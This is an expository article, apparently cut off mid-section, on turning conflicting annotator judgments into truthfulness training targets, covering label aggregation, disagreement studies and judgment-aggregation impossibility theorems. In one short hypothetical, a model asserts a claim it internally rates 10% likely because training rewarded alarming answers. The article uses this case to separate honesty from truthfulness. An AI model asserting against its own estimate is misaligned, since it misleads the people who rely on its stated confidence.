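# Aggregating Conflicting Human Judgments into a Training Target for Truthfulness

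## Turning annotators' judgments into a training target

In artificial intelligence research, truthfulness is the property of asserting what is true. To train a language model for it, developers need examples of true and false statements. Much of this material comes from annotators, people who judge training or test items, for example by marking a claim true or false. Annotators often disagree, even about plain matters of fact, but training requires something definite for the model to reproduce. Developers therefore have to choose an aggregation rule, a procedure that combines several people's judgments into one. The resulting label, probability or score is the training target.

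Theorists of judgment aggregation have proved that no rule for combining judgments has every property one would want. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a kind of election in which annotators vote for the label that seems to them to fit best. When the vote is split, a developer can merge the votes into a single target or use a method that learns directly from the conflicting labels, which supporters of perspectivism recommend.

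### One claim, from votes to target

In an invented example, claim R is "the city's tap water broke the legal lead limit in 2024". R is true exactly when P, "the measured level was above the limit", and Q, "the limit applied to those samples", are both true. Three annotators investigate and answer as follows.

| | P: level above the limit | Q: limit applied | R: limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
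| Annotator 2 | yes | no | no |
| Annotator 3 | no | yes | no |

Each annotator is consistent. Annotator 2 thinks the level was too high but the samples fell under some other rule, and so rejects R. Annotator 3 thinks the limit applied and the water met it, and so also rejects R.

Suppose the developer collects only the answers on R, one yes and two noes. Majority voting gives R the hard label "false", where a hard label is a single category for an item. The developer could instead record a soft label, a distribution over the categories, which here would be one third "true" and two thirds "false". Hard labels are more common, according to Bachmann and colleagues, and developers usually choose them by majority or plurality vote, sometimes giving more weight to annotators they consider reliable.

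Training then works on the gap between the target and the model's output. The model reads the claim, often together with some evidence, and outputs a probability p that the claim is true. Write t for the share of the target that lies on "true", which is 0 for the hard label above and 1/3 for the soft one. A standard penalty, the cross-entropy loss, is

−t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p),

and it is smallest when p equals t. The hard label therefore pushes the model's probability for R towards 0, while the soft label pulls it towards one third. The training program repeats this over thousands of claims, each time adjusting the model's internal parameters a little to lower the penalty. In the process the model picks up which features of claims and evidence go with which verdict, and it carries these patterns over to claims that no annotator has seen.

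The hard label omits Annotator 1's opinion, and neither kind of label records that Annotators 2 and 3 reject R for reasons that contradict each other. Such superficial agreement also occurs in real data. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) examines annotators' own explanations of their labels in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In about 13% of the data, annotators gave the same label but understood the text differently.

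Many datasets offer fewer than three votes per claim. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) contains 87,026 claims, each with a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information) and the Wikipedia sentences or table cells used as evidence. About a tenth of the annotations served as a quality check, with two or three people judging the same claim, but the researchers left the duplicate answers out of the finished dataset. In effect, one annotator decided the verdict for each claim, and the researchers then trained a model to predict that verdict from the claim and its evidence.

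Human labels can also influence training indirectly, by determining which model supplies the training targets. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) built a tool that checks long answers from language models against Google search results. Three annotators judged 320 claims. All three judged the same 50, and they divided the other 270 among themselves. For the shared claims, the researchers used the majority verdict, or "inconclusive" if there was no majority. They compared several language models with the human verdicts and found that GPT-4o matched most closely, so they trained a smaller model on GPT-4o's verdicts, drawn from a pool of 13,403.

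### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

A model that reproduces its targets perfectly is truthful only to the extent that the labels are correct. Honesty is a separate property, which requires the model's statements to match what it represents as true and to express a matching level of confidence.

Suppose R is true and the water did break the limit. One model's internal estimate gives R a probability of 10%, but the model asserts R because its training rewarded alarming answers about drinking water. The assertion is truthful, but it is dishonest because it contradicts the model's own estimate. Another model learned from a faulty laboratory summary and gives R a probability of 5%. It is being honest but untruthful when it answers that the city almost certainly stayed within the limit.

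Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove correct. If a calibrated model calls each of a hundred claims 70% likely, about seventy of them are true. Calibration has to be measured over many answers, and it doesn't make a model useful by itself. In FEVEROUS, 56% of the claims have the verdict "supported", so a model that gave every claim a 56% chance of support would be well calibrated without distinguishing any claim from another. The soft label of one third on R is the share of annotators who accepted it, which doesn't guarantee that a third of the claims with such a vote are true.

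### Why annotators disagree about facts

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) separate annotation error, where someone gives a label for an invalid reason, from human label variation, where people give different labels for valid reasons. The distinction matters for a training target because an error can be replaced with the correct label, but when the variation is valid there may be no correct label to recover. The two are hard to tell apart from the votes alone, so the researchers had annotators check their own and each other's labels in a second round, and some of the variation remained.

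Most studies report disagreement using a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement. The usual one is κ (kappa), equal to (A − C)/(1 − C), where A is the share of answers that agree and C is the share that would agree by chance. Two people who agree on 80% of items when chance would give 50% have a κ of 0.6. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Krippendorff's α (alpha) uses the same scale. Values from different datasets are only loosely comparable because the labels and tasks differ.

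**Different evidence.** In FEVEROUS, annotators searched Wikipedia for their own evidence. On the claims that more than one person checked, κ for the verdict was 0.65. It rose to 0.92 on the 42% of these claims where annotators had chosen identical evidence, and Aly and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from the search for evidence. Consistent with this, one annotator had answered "not enough information" in a third of the two-person disagreements, although that verdict applies to only 5% of the claims.

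However, the jump to 0.92 probably overstates how much shared evidence would raise agreement. Annotators in this comparison chose their own evidence, and claims on which two people independently pick the same sentences are likely to be the easy ones. Aly and colleagues mention TabFact, a dataset whose annotators receive the correct evidence along with the claim, and agreement there was 0.75.

Gaps in an annotator's evidence don't change the correct answer. If Annotator 3 has seen only the yearly average for the city's water, but the limit applies to single samples, P is still true or false, and the full laboratory table would settle which. Counting votes is a problem because two annotators who missed the decisive page can outvote one who found it.

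**Error.** Plain mistakes also leave one correct answer. Some of the opposite verdicts in FEVEROUS arose because annotators had to count a large number of table cells and miscounted, others because someone overlooked a false detail in a long claim. Song and colleagues gave three annotators the same search results for 50 claims. All three agreed on 82% of them and two of three on a further 14%, for a κ of 0.73. Looking through the nine claims without full agreement, the researchers found four causes:

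- a slip, such as a misread name;
- a difference in interpretation, for instance over "can" in the claim and "could" in the evidence;
- a claim so long and complex that it was hard to verify;
- evidence that supported the claim only through an intermediate step of reasoning, which an annotator could miss.

Nine cases are too few to show how common each cause is. The high agreement also doesn't mean that the annotators could always settle whether a claim was true. Of the 41 claims on which everyone agreed, 15 were labeled "inconclusive" because the search results did not settle the matter. Song and colleagues later merged "inconclusive" with "contradicted" into "unsupported". A model trained on that target learns to detect missing support rather than falsehood.

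Collecting more votes does not necessarily cancel out annotators' mistakes. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) examines labels for factual consistency. Of the items that crowd workers unanimously called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original label and the final corrected one, which suggests that the workers were inattentive. When annotators revised their labels, 69.3% of the changes went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", mostly because one person had found a fault that the other had missed. Annotators evidently miss real inconsistencies more easily than they imagine false ones. If that holds for false claims in general, careless annotators will tend to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote will preserve them.

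People are also inconsistent with themselves. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should measure each annotator's agreement with their own earlier answers as well as agreement between annotators. It found that annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks, according to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026). If the inconsistency is pure chance, two people with exactly the same leanings on every item would also disagree about a quarter of the time, because the second person's answer would be equivalent to a repeat answer from the first. Substantial disagreement could therefore arise without any difference in views. The rate may be lower for checking facts against documents.

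Annotators can disagree with their own earlier labels more often in other tasks. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert relabeled the same three Sumerian myths at intervals of five weeks to ten months, and agreement with their own earlier labels was low, with a κ of 0.17 to 0.29. The labels named each passage's function in the story, which has no correct answer, so these figures are a poor guide to laboratory results.

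Annotators can disagree because the wording is ambiguous. "Broke the limit" could mean that one household's sample was too high, or that the average was. Each reading has its own answer, so the sentence has no single answer until somebody picks a reading. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* traces much of the variation in its data to this kind of ambiguity, which led annotators to judge the truth of different content in the same sentence.

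Annotators still disagree when they all see the same documents. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) took 560 claims from a language model's answers to questions about the news. Four recruited annotators and one of the researchers checked each claim against the same nine or ten articles. The annotators could mark any label as uncertain and were promised that doing so would not count against them. Krippendorff's α across all five people was 0.49. It was 0.68 for the 56% of claims where nobody reported uncertainty and 0.38 for the rest. Agreement was also lower on uncertain claims in AmbiFC, an earlier dataset of claims with short passages as evidence.

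Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed the splits and attributed some to error and others to reasonable differences in how people had interpreted the claim or the articles. They do not say how many belonged to each group. Asking annotators whether they feel uncertain is an easy way to find difficult claims, but α was only 0.68 among people who all felt sure, where 1 is perfect agreement. The question can miss disagreements that come from different readings, because an annotator who has noticed only one reading has no reason to feel uncertain.

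**Standards of proof.** Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer and mentions no tie to Canada, but it doesn't explicitly deny one. Under FEVER's rules, annotators needed explicit evidence to refute a claim, so they would label "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough information". Aly and colleagues considered that verdict unnatural. For FEVEROUS, the successor to FEVER, they told annotators to ask themselves, "Would you consider yourself misled by the claim given the evidence you found?" By that test, the claim is refuted.

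*AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a dataset of 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. It also allows "refuted" for Shakira, because so much is known about her. The paper contrasts her case with the claim that a Covid-19 curfew was Kenya's first nationwide curfew since independence. Annotators may find no record of an earlier one, but such a record might well exist only on paper, so the guidelines call for "not enough evidence".

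The question of Shakira's citizenship has one answer, but the correct label for the claim depends on how much proof the guidelines require. Where the guidelines leave this to judgment, two careful people can give different labels without either being wrong. In the tap-water case, Annotator 2 may reject Q simply because no document states that the limit covered those samples, while Annotator 1 may accept it because no document mentions an exception.

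Xu and Jurgens survey many studies of how annotators' gender, race, age and politics correlate with their labels. The effects are clearest for socially charged material. Annotators' political and racial attitudes correlate with what they judge toxic, and community members label gang-related language differently from academic annotators. For less charged tasks, such as natural language inference, demographic traits do not consistently explain differences in labels, and Xu and Jurgens warn against predicting an individual's labels from their group.

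An annotator's identity doesn't affect how much lead was in the water. It may affect how much they trust the utility's own report, and therefore which evidence they accept, but P still has one correct answer. If the claim contains a value judgment, such as whether the city's response was "acceptable", there may be no answer that all informed people must accept.

### What dataset builders do with a split

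Since disagreement has mixed causes, dataset builders rarely settle every label by vote. Metropolitansky and Larson used the majority label for 81% of their claims. For the rest, they used the label of the researcher who had annotated alongside the recruited annotators. They did this when there was no majority, when the claim needed articles the recruited annotators had not seen, or when those annotators had misapplied the instructions or missed evidence. This probably removes some errors, but it also lets one person decide some of the claims on which readings differed.

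AVERITEC uses a more elaborate procedure. One annotator reads the fact-checkers' article, writes questions and answers that set out the evidence, and gives a verdict. Another, who sees the questions and answers but not the article, gives a verdict independently. If the two verdicts differ, new annotators repeat both steps, and if the verdicts still differ, the claim is discarded. Between 24% and 28% of the claims, depending on the portion of the dataset, went through the second round. That share is an imperfect measure of disagreement, because a common reason for the second round was that the first annotator had relied on evidence without writing it down.

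Annotators first rewrite claims that make no sense out of context, so that "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" becomes a claim about Nigeria. Rewriting can't fix every claim, so the last check of the second round offers an extra label, "Claim Too Vague", for claims that the annotator can understand but whose intended meaning is too uncertain. The guidelines give "Ohio is the best state" as an example. The label separates claims without a settled meaning from claims without enough evidence, which a true-or-false vote would mix together.

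To test the finished dataset, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second set of annotators gather evidence and give verdicts afresh for 100 claims. The new verdicts matched the originals about 71% of the time, even though claims with unresolved disputes had already been removed. This corresponds to the reported κ of 0.619, which treats all four possible verdicts as equally likely by chance. Fleiss's κ, which accounts for how often annotators use each verdict, is lower, at 0.503, because around 60% of the claims were refuted, which makes chance agreement more likely.

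This kind of filter compares only verdicts, and annotators can reach the same verdict while disagreeing about the reasons for it. If the tap-water claim had gone to Annotators 1 and 2, their disagreement would have sent it to a second round. If it had gone to Annotators 2 and 3, both would have rejected it, and R would have entered the dataset as refuted even though they disagree about both P and Q.

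## Why majority votes on linked claims can contradict each other

Suppose the developer collects all nine answers in the tap-water table instead of only the three on R. Majority voting on each claim then produces contradictory labels. Annotators 1 and 2 say that the level was above the limit, so P is labeled true. Annotators 1 and 3 say that the limit applied to the samples, so Q is labeled true. But Annotators 2 and 3 say that the city did not break the limit, so R is labeled false, although R is true exactly when P and Q are both true.

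None of the annotators holds this combination of views, and at least one of the three labels must be wrong, regardless of what the water contained. Training will not correct the mistake, because the cross-entropy loss scores each claim separately. A model that fits its targets perfectly labels P and Q true and R false.

A judgment set is one person's yes-or-no answers to several linked claims, and the agenda is those claims and their negations. A discursive dilemma occurs when each person's judgment set is consistent but the majority verdicts contradict each other.

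### From courts to groups in general

Two American legal theorists, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, came to the problem by studying courts with several judges. In their best-known example, three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages for breach of contract. The law requires damages if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. The defendant wins two to one if the judges vote on the outcome, but loses if they vote on each point and apply the law to the results. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox. Most accounts date it to Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 paper, but Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, traces it to a 1992 article by Kornhauser alone.

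The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2001 that any group can have the same problem when it reasons about connected questions. In one of his examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different condition and accepts the other two. Every condition therefore wins by two votes to one, but all three employees oppose the sacrifice, so even a unanimous conclusion can contradict the majority votes on the conditions it depends on.

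List and Pettit (2002) formalized the problem in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Kornhauser and Sager had compared two ways of reaching a decision. List and Pettit instead ask whether the whole set of majority verdicts is consistent, which doesn't require dividing the claims into premises and conclusions. Mongin objects that this reconstruction makes the legal doctrine one more proposition on which judges vote, when a court may treat it as a fixed rule. In the tap-water case, all three annotators accept the definition that links the claims. If they disagreed about whether "broke the limit" means P and Q together, the link would be a fourth claim to label.

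Majority votes on some linked claims never contradict each other. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, proves that with an odd number of voters, majority voting is always consistent exactly when the logical constraints reduce to statements about at most two claims each. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. If majorities accepted two claims that exclude each other, the shared member would have accepted both, which no consistent person does. But three majorities can have no member in common, as in the tap-water case.

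A developer can use majority votes without contradiction for "the level was above 20 micrograms" and "the level was above 10 micrograms", where the first claim implies the second, and for a whole series of such thresholds. Majority votes can contradict each other when the claims include a minimally inconsistent set of three or more, which is a set that is contradictory as a whole but becomes consistent when any one claim is dropped. An example is {P, Q, not R}, where P and Q together imply R. Condorcet's eighteenth-century voting paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, has the same structure.

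### The impossibility theorem

A developer might hope that some other rule would treat annotators and claims as evenly as majority voting does and still avoid contradictions. List and Pettit prove that no such rule exists. Their theorem applies to two or more people and to any agenda that contains two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the negation of that claim. P, Q, R and "not R" fit this description. The theorem places three conditions on the rule:

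- **Universal domain.** The rule accepts every possible combination of judgment sets, provided that each person's own set is complete and consistent.
- **Anonymity.** The collective judgments stay the same if the people exchange their judgment sets.
- **Systematicity.** Write 1 for each person who accepts a claim and 0 for each who doesn't. A single function f turns this row of n digits into the collective answer, and the same f applies to every claim on the agenda, including the negations, whatever the combination of judgment sets.

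Systematicity combines independence, which requires the verdict on a claim to depend only on people's judgments of that claim, with neutrality, which requires the same standard for all claims.

The output must be complete, meaning that for every claim the group accepts either the claim or its negation. It must also be consistent, which List and Pettit define narrowly as never accepting both a claim and its negation. They also require deductive closure, meaning that the group accepts every claim on the agenda that follows from others it has accepted. Together, the last two requirements amount to consistency in the ordinary sense. The theorem is that no aggregation rule satisfies universal domain, anonymity and systematicity and always gives a complete, consistent and deductively closed result.

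The tap-water votes prove the result for three people. Under systematicity and anonymity, whether the rule accepts a claim depends only on how many people support it. P, Q and "not R" each have two supporters, so the rule must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because P and Q together entail R. If it accepts none, it must accept "not P", "not Q" and R by completeness, which is also a contradiction because R entails P.

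The same argument works for any larger odd number n. Suppose one person accepts only P, another accepts only Q, (n − 1)/2 people accept both, and the remaining (n − 3)/2 accept neither. P then has 1 + (n − 1)/2 = (n + 1)/2 supporters, and so does Q. "Not R" is supported by the two people who accept only one of P and Q and the (n − 3)/2 who accept neither, so it also has 2 + (n − 3)/2 = (n + 1)/2 supporters. With five people, for example, each of the three claims has three supporters. Because the three claims have equal support, the rule must again accept all of them or none.

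If the number of people is even, half might accept P, Q and R while the other half reject all three. R and "not R" then have equal support. Accepting both would make the group's judgments inconsistent, while accepting neither would leave them incomplete.

The proof doesn't depend on the larger side winning, so it also rules out a two-thirds threshold, and even siding with the minority, as long as the rule meets the three conditions and must settle every claim.

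Giving annotators unequal votes does not help either. Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showed in 2006, as Mongin explains, that the impossibility result still holds if anonymity is replaced with the much weaker condition that the rule is not a dictatorship, which always adopts one fixed person's judgment set. Suppose a developer gives Annotator 1 a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each. Any two annotators still outweigh the third, so the weighted vote still accepts P and Q and rejects R. If Annotator 1's weight exceeds one half, the contradiction disappears because the other two can no longer change the outcome.

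### Which groups of claims the later theorems cover

Systematicity is the easiest condition to doubt. Mongin thinks it has technical advantages but no normative standing, and a fact-checker may have good reason to demand more support for "true" than for "false". Later theorists therefore studied weaker conditions and worked out exactly which agendas still make aggregation impossible. *Judgment aggregation* (List, 2012) compares four of their results, which depend on three properties of the agenda.

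An agenda is non-simple if it contains a minimally inconsistent set of at least three claims. It is even-number-negatable if negating an even number of claims in some minimally inconsistent set makes that set consistent. The tap-water agenda has both properties, because {P, Q, not R} is a minimally inconsistent set of three claims, and negating P and Q gives {not P, not Q, not R}, which is consistent. An agenda is totally blocked if a chain of deductions leads from any answer on any claim to any answer on any other, where each step may take further answers on the agenda as given.

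Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, use the "P and Q" agenda, where R is the claim "P and Q", to show how total blockedness can fail. If Q is true, then "P is true" implies "R is true". If R is false, then "P is true" implies "Q is false". But no such step goes from one claim being false to another being true. For example, an annotator who learns that P is false can conclude only that R is also false.

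All four theorems assume at least three people, universal domain, and complete and consistent output. Two also require the rule to be monotone, meaning that an extra vote for a claim never turns its label from true to false. Two require it to preserve unanimity, so that a claim everyone accepts is labelled true.

| Theorem | Agenda | Further conditions on the rule | Rules that remain | Covers P, Q and R? |
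|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nehring and Puppe | non-simple | systematic, monotone | dictatorships | yes |
| Dietrich and List | non-simple, even-number-negatable | systematic | dictatorships and inverse dictatorships | yes |
| Nehring and Puppe | non-simple, totally blocked | independent, monotone, preserves unanimity | dictatorships | no |
| Dokow and Holzman | non-simple, totally blocked, even-number-negatable | independent, preserves unanimity | dictatorships | no |

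An inverse dictatorship always adopts the opposite of one person's answers. The converse of each theorem also holds, so if an agenda lacks the properties in its row, other rules meet the conditions. Nehring and Puppe (2010), in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, defend the monotonicity condition by arguing that it is hard to imagine independent rules without it being used in practice.

Rankings are totally blocked. Suppose annotators judge, with no ties, whether the school's water has more lead than the library's, the library's more than the station's, and the school's more than the station's. This is equivalent to ranking three candidates, and Dokow and Holzman derive from their theorem the version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility result that applies to strict rankings. Any rule that labels each comparison using only the votes on that comparison, respects unanimity and never produces contradictory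 labels must always copy the same annotator.

The even-number-negatability requirement rules out an exception. Take the claims "the January sample was too high", "the July sample was too high" and "the two samples gave the same result". With three annotators, a developer can avoid every contradiction by labelling a claim true if an odd number of them accept it, so one or three votes make it true but two make it false. Dokow and Holzman call this way of avoiding dictatorship narrow and unattractive. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (Filmus, 2025) extends their work to rules that need not respect unanimity.

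### Requiring everyone to agree

Since the last two theorems in the table don't cover P, Q and R, some independent rule should work for those claims. One such rule labels a claim true if every annotator says it is true, and false otherwise. Everyone accepts R exactly when everyone accepts both P and Q, so the three labels are always consistent. In the tap-water case, it labels all three claims false. The rule is anonymous and independent but not neutral, because a claim needs three votes to be labeled true but only one to be labeled false.

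Requiring unanimity for the label "true" fails for "or". Suppose Annotators 1 and 2 think that only the January sample was too high, and Annotator 3 thinks that only the July sample was. All three accept "at least one sample was too high", so that claim is labeled "true". Neither the claim about January nor the claim about July has unanimous support, so both are labeled "false", which contradicts the first label. A rule that needs only one vote for "true" handles "or" correctly but fails for "and". If one annotator accepts only P, another accepts only Q and the third accepts neither, the rule labels P true and Q true but labels the claim "P and Q" false.

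When R is "P and Q", unanimity is the only quota rule that never produces contradictory labels. A quota rule labels P, Q and R true when at least a, b and c of the n annotators, respectively, accept them. If exactly c people accept R and nobody else accepts P, then R is labelled true and P has only c votes, so a can't be larger than c. The same goes for b. If instead a people accept P and b accept Q, with as little overlap as possible, only a + b − n people accept both. P and Q are then labelled true, so R must be too, which requires a + b − n to be at least c. Since a and b are at most c, all three quotas must equal n. The inequalities that Nehring and Puppe give for anonymous, monotone rules lead to the same result.

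A news article could easily contain both "both samples were too high" and "at least one sample was too high", alongside the claims about each sample. The first claim would require unanimity and the second a quota of one, so no set of quotas works for the whole group. Because "or" allows deductions from "false" to "true" that "and" does not, this agenda also meets Dokow and Holzman's conditions, which leaves dictatorships as the only option.

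Requiring unanimity can also mislabel many true claims, even where it produces consistent labels. If each of three annotators independently recognises a true claim 80% of the time, all three do so only 51% of the time, so the rule would label nearly half of the true claims false.

### What each labelling pipeline gives up

Every pipeline that labels linked claims has to give up something on the theorem's list. The table translates the conditions into labelling practice.

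| Condition | Meaning for labels | A practice that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for any consistent answers | Training annotators until their answers follow a common pattern |
| Anonymity | It doesn't matter who gave which answers | Letting one annotator or expert decide |
| Independence | Only votes on a claim affect its label | Voting on P and Q and deducing R |
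| Neutrality | All claims and their negations face the same standard | Requiring unanimity for "true", or counting ties as "false" |
| Completeness | Every claim gets a label | Discarding disputed claims |
| Consistency | All the labels could be true together | Majority voting on each claim |

Giving up a condition doesn't guarantee consistency. Weighted voting gives up anonymity and still produces the tap-water contradiction. Counting ties as "false" settles disagreements between two annotators but changes nothing when there are three.

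**Universal domain.** Majority labels stay consistent under some patterns of disagreement. Suppose annotators differ only in how much proof they demand, and they can be ordered from most lenient to strictest so that everyone who accepts a given claim is at one end. With an odd number of annotators, the middle one is in the majority on every claim, so the majority labels match that person's judgments, which are consistent. List and Pettit call this pattern unidimensional alignment. The tap-water annotators don't fit it, because Annotator 2 is the one who doubts Q and Annotator 3 is the one who doubts P. Clearer guidelines or discussion might bring annotators closer to this pattern, but a developer can't count on that for every group of claims.

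**Anonymity.** If one annotator labels the whole group of claims, the labels are consistent as long as that person is, but everyone else's judgments are ignored. List and Pettit also describe a milder arrangement in which an authority steps in only when the majority votes on linked claims conflict, which requires someone to notice the conflict. Mixing one person's labels with majority labels for other reasons, as Metropolitansky and Larson did, can't guarantee consistency across linked claims.

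List considers **independence** the most promising condition to relax. Premise-based voting relaxes it by deducing R from the votes on P and Q, and distance-based rules relax it by choosing the consistent set of labels closest to all the votes. Both can give a claim a label that most annotators reject.

**Completeness.** A developer can discard disputed claims, as AVERITEC does, or set a threshold for labelling. For linked claims, a threshold below unanimity can work. Suppose a developer labels a claim true or false only when more than two thirds of the annotators agree. If P, Q and "not R" all passed, fewer than a third of the annotators would reject each one. Together, the rejections could not cover the whole group, so at least one annotator would accept all three, which no consistent person does. In general, the share of annotators who agree must exceed (k − 1)/k, where k is the size of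 the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda. For k = 3, this means unanimity with three annotators and four votes with five.

The remaining labels are consistent but can have gaps. If seven of ten annotators accept P, seven accept Q and four accept both, P and Q pass the two-thirds threshold. Six annotators reject R, which is too few for a label. The dataset then labels P and Q true but omits R, which follows from them. The developer could add R by deduction, but this would give up independence and label as true a claim that most annotators reject.

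Soft labels fall outside the theorem, because they record shares of votes where the theorem requires a yes or a no.

### When annotators or datasets cover only some of the claims

The theorem assumes that everyone judges every claim on the agenda, which seldom happens in annotation projects. In VERISCORE and FEVEROUS, most verdicts came from a single annotator.

List and Pettit point out that their theorem still holds if a rule must accept incomplete or inconsistent judgment sets as well as complete and consistent ones, because a rule that fails on the narrower range of input also fails on any wider range that includes it. This argument doesn't cover a project in which nobody judges the whole group of linked claims, since the proof uses combinations of judgment sets that never occur there.

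The proof's central step still holds when different people judge each claim. Suppose three people judge P, three others judge Q and three others judge R. Two of three accept P, two of three accept Q, and two of three reject R. A rule that counts only supporters and treats all claims alike must still accept P, Q and "not R" together or reject them together. But there is no longer any assurance that each person was consistent, so the contradiction may come from the choice of annotators rather than from how the rule combined their views.

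Some remedies are also weaker when different people judge different claims. Even the unanimity rule gives contradictory labels if everyone who judges P and Q accepts them and everyone in a different group rejects R. A dictatorship guarantees consistency only if the same person decides all the linked claims. With one annotator per claim, giving P to Annotator 1, Q to Annotator 3 and R to Annotator 2 produces the answers yes, yes and no, so the labels can contradict each other even without a vote.

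A second objection is that training sets rarely label linked claims together. If a dataset contains R but neither P nor Q, the agenda is just R and "not R". The theorem then doesn't apply, and a majority vote among an odd number of annotators can't contradict itself, although the resulting label can still be wrong.

Linked claims can also enter a dataset separately. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, in June to raise defence spending, and in September on whether to cut spending elsewhere. The earlier decisions bear on the later one even though the party never considered them together. Similarly, P could come from a newspaper article, Q from a regulator's notice and R from a question about the city. A model may train on all three labels although no annotator or developer has compared them. The theorem limits what any rule can guarantee for the dataset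 as a whole, but it doesn't imply that a particular dataset contains a contradiction.

### How often contradictions arise

If three annotators each chose a consistent set of judgments on the tap-water claims at random, the chance that their majority votes would contradict each other would be about 9.4%. Each annotator has four consistent sets to choose from: accept P and Q, accept only P, accept only Q, or accept neither. Three annotators can combine these in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways. The majority votes contradict each other only if one annotator accepts both claims, one accepts only P and one accepts only Q. Those three sets can be assigned to three people in six ways, which gives a probability of 6/64.

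Real annotators don't choose at random. List (2001), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculates the chance of a contradiction for other probabilities, assuming that annotators judge independently and all have the same probabilities. Some results follow.

| Chance of accepting both / only P / only Q / neither | 3 annotators | 11 annotators | 101 annotators |
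|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9.4% | 21.6% | 25.0% |
| 30% / 25% / 25% / 20% | 11.3% | 32.1% | 71.1% |
| 49% / 20% / 20% / 11% | 11.8% | 35.7% | 58.0% |
| 55% / 20% / 20% / 5% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 15.6% |

In the first row, a large group almost certainly rejects R, because each person has only a one-quarter chance of accepting it. P and Q each have an even chance of winning a majority, so both win about a quarter of the time. In the second row, each person has a 55% chance of accepting P and the same chance of accepting Q, but only a 30% chance of accepting both. As the group grows, the vote shares settle near these values and a contradiction becomes almost certain. In the last row, most people are expected to accept both claims, so the contradiction rate eventually falls toward zero as the group grows. However, contradictions are still more than twice as common with 11 annotators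 as with three.

For three annotators, the chance of a contradiction under these assumptions is six times the product of the first three probabilities. Its maximum is 2/9, or about 22%, when each annotator is equally likely to accept both claims, only P, or only Q, and never rejects both.

List also connects the problem with competence, the probability that an annotator judges a claim correctly. Suppose P and Q are both true, and each annotator's judgments of the two are independent. With a competence of 70% on each, an annotator accepts both claims only 49% of the time. As the number of annotators grows, the chance that majorities correctly accept P and Q but wrongly reject R approaches 100%. The same is true whenever competence on both claims is between 50% and about 70.7%, the square root of one half. Above that level, the chance of a contradiction approaches zero. It also approaches zero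 if P or Q is false and competence on both exceeds 50%.

With only three annotators, each correct 80% of the time on P and on Q, the majority votes contradict each other about 9.8% of the time when P and Q are both true, 2.5% when one is false, and 0.6% when both are false. Contradictions are therefore most likely when R is true, and in those cases the wrong label is the "false" on R.

The critical level of competence rises with the number of parts in a claim. For a claim that is true only if all of its k parts are true, it is the k-th root of one half, which is about 87% for five parts and 93% for ten. Annotators who are good at checking single facts could still produce contradictory majorities on long claims.

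Independence between annotators is a strong assumption, since people who read the same misleading page tend to make the same mistake. Liu and Xia (2021) partly relax it in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*. In their model, an adversary chooses each person's probability distribution over judgment sets from a permitted collection. People's underlying tendencies can therefore be related in any way, but the random variation around them is still independent. The analysis covers any number of premises, any logical link between premises and conclusion, and any fixed voting thresholds, but it assumes that every judgment set has some minimum probability.

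Liu and Xia prove that as the number of people n grows, the highest chance the adversary can achieve is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, or stays above some fixed level. The lowest achievable chance also follows one of these four patterns. For majority votes on P, Q and R, the chance shrinks exponentially if the permitted distributions give a 64% or 70% probability to accepting both claims. It doesn't vanish if they consist of the even four-way split and a distribution with 4% on accepting neither claim and 32% on each of the other three judgment sets. The 1/√n pattern requires the conclusion to depend on a single premise, as when R simply restates P and the two votes break ties differently.

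The result also proves that under purely random choice, the chance of a contradiction stays above a fixed level as the group grows. List had calculated this case but had no proof for large groups. These results describe how the chance changes with group size, and they do not give a percentage for the three or five annotators who usually judge a claim. Liu and Xia tested the results on simulated votes. They note that a lack of datasets has held back empirical work, partly because many classic applications, such as court decisions, are rare and confidential.

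## Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

A developer can avoid contradictory labels on the tap-water claims by putting only some of them to a vote. The two best-known ways to do this both treat P and Q as premises and R as the conclusion, but they give R opposite labels.

In the premise-based procedure, the annotators vote on P and on Q. The developer labels each premise by majority and then deduces the label for R. P and Q each get two votes for "true" and one for "false", so R gets the label "true".

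In the conclusion-based procedure, each annotator privately uses their own views of P and Q to decide whether R is true, and reports only that answer. The annotators vote two to one against R, so R gets the label "false", and P and Q get no labels.

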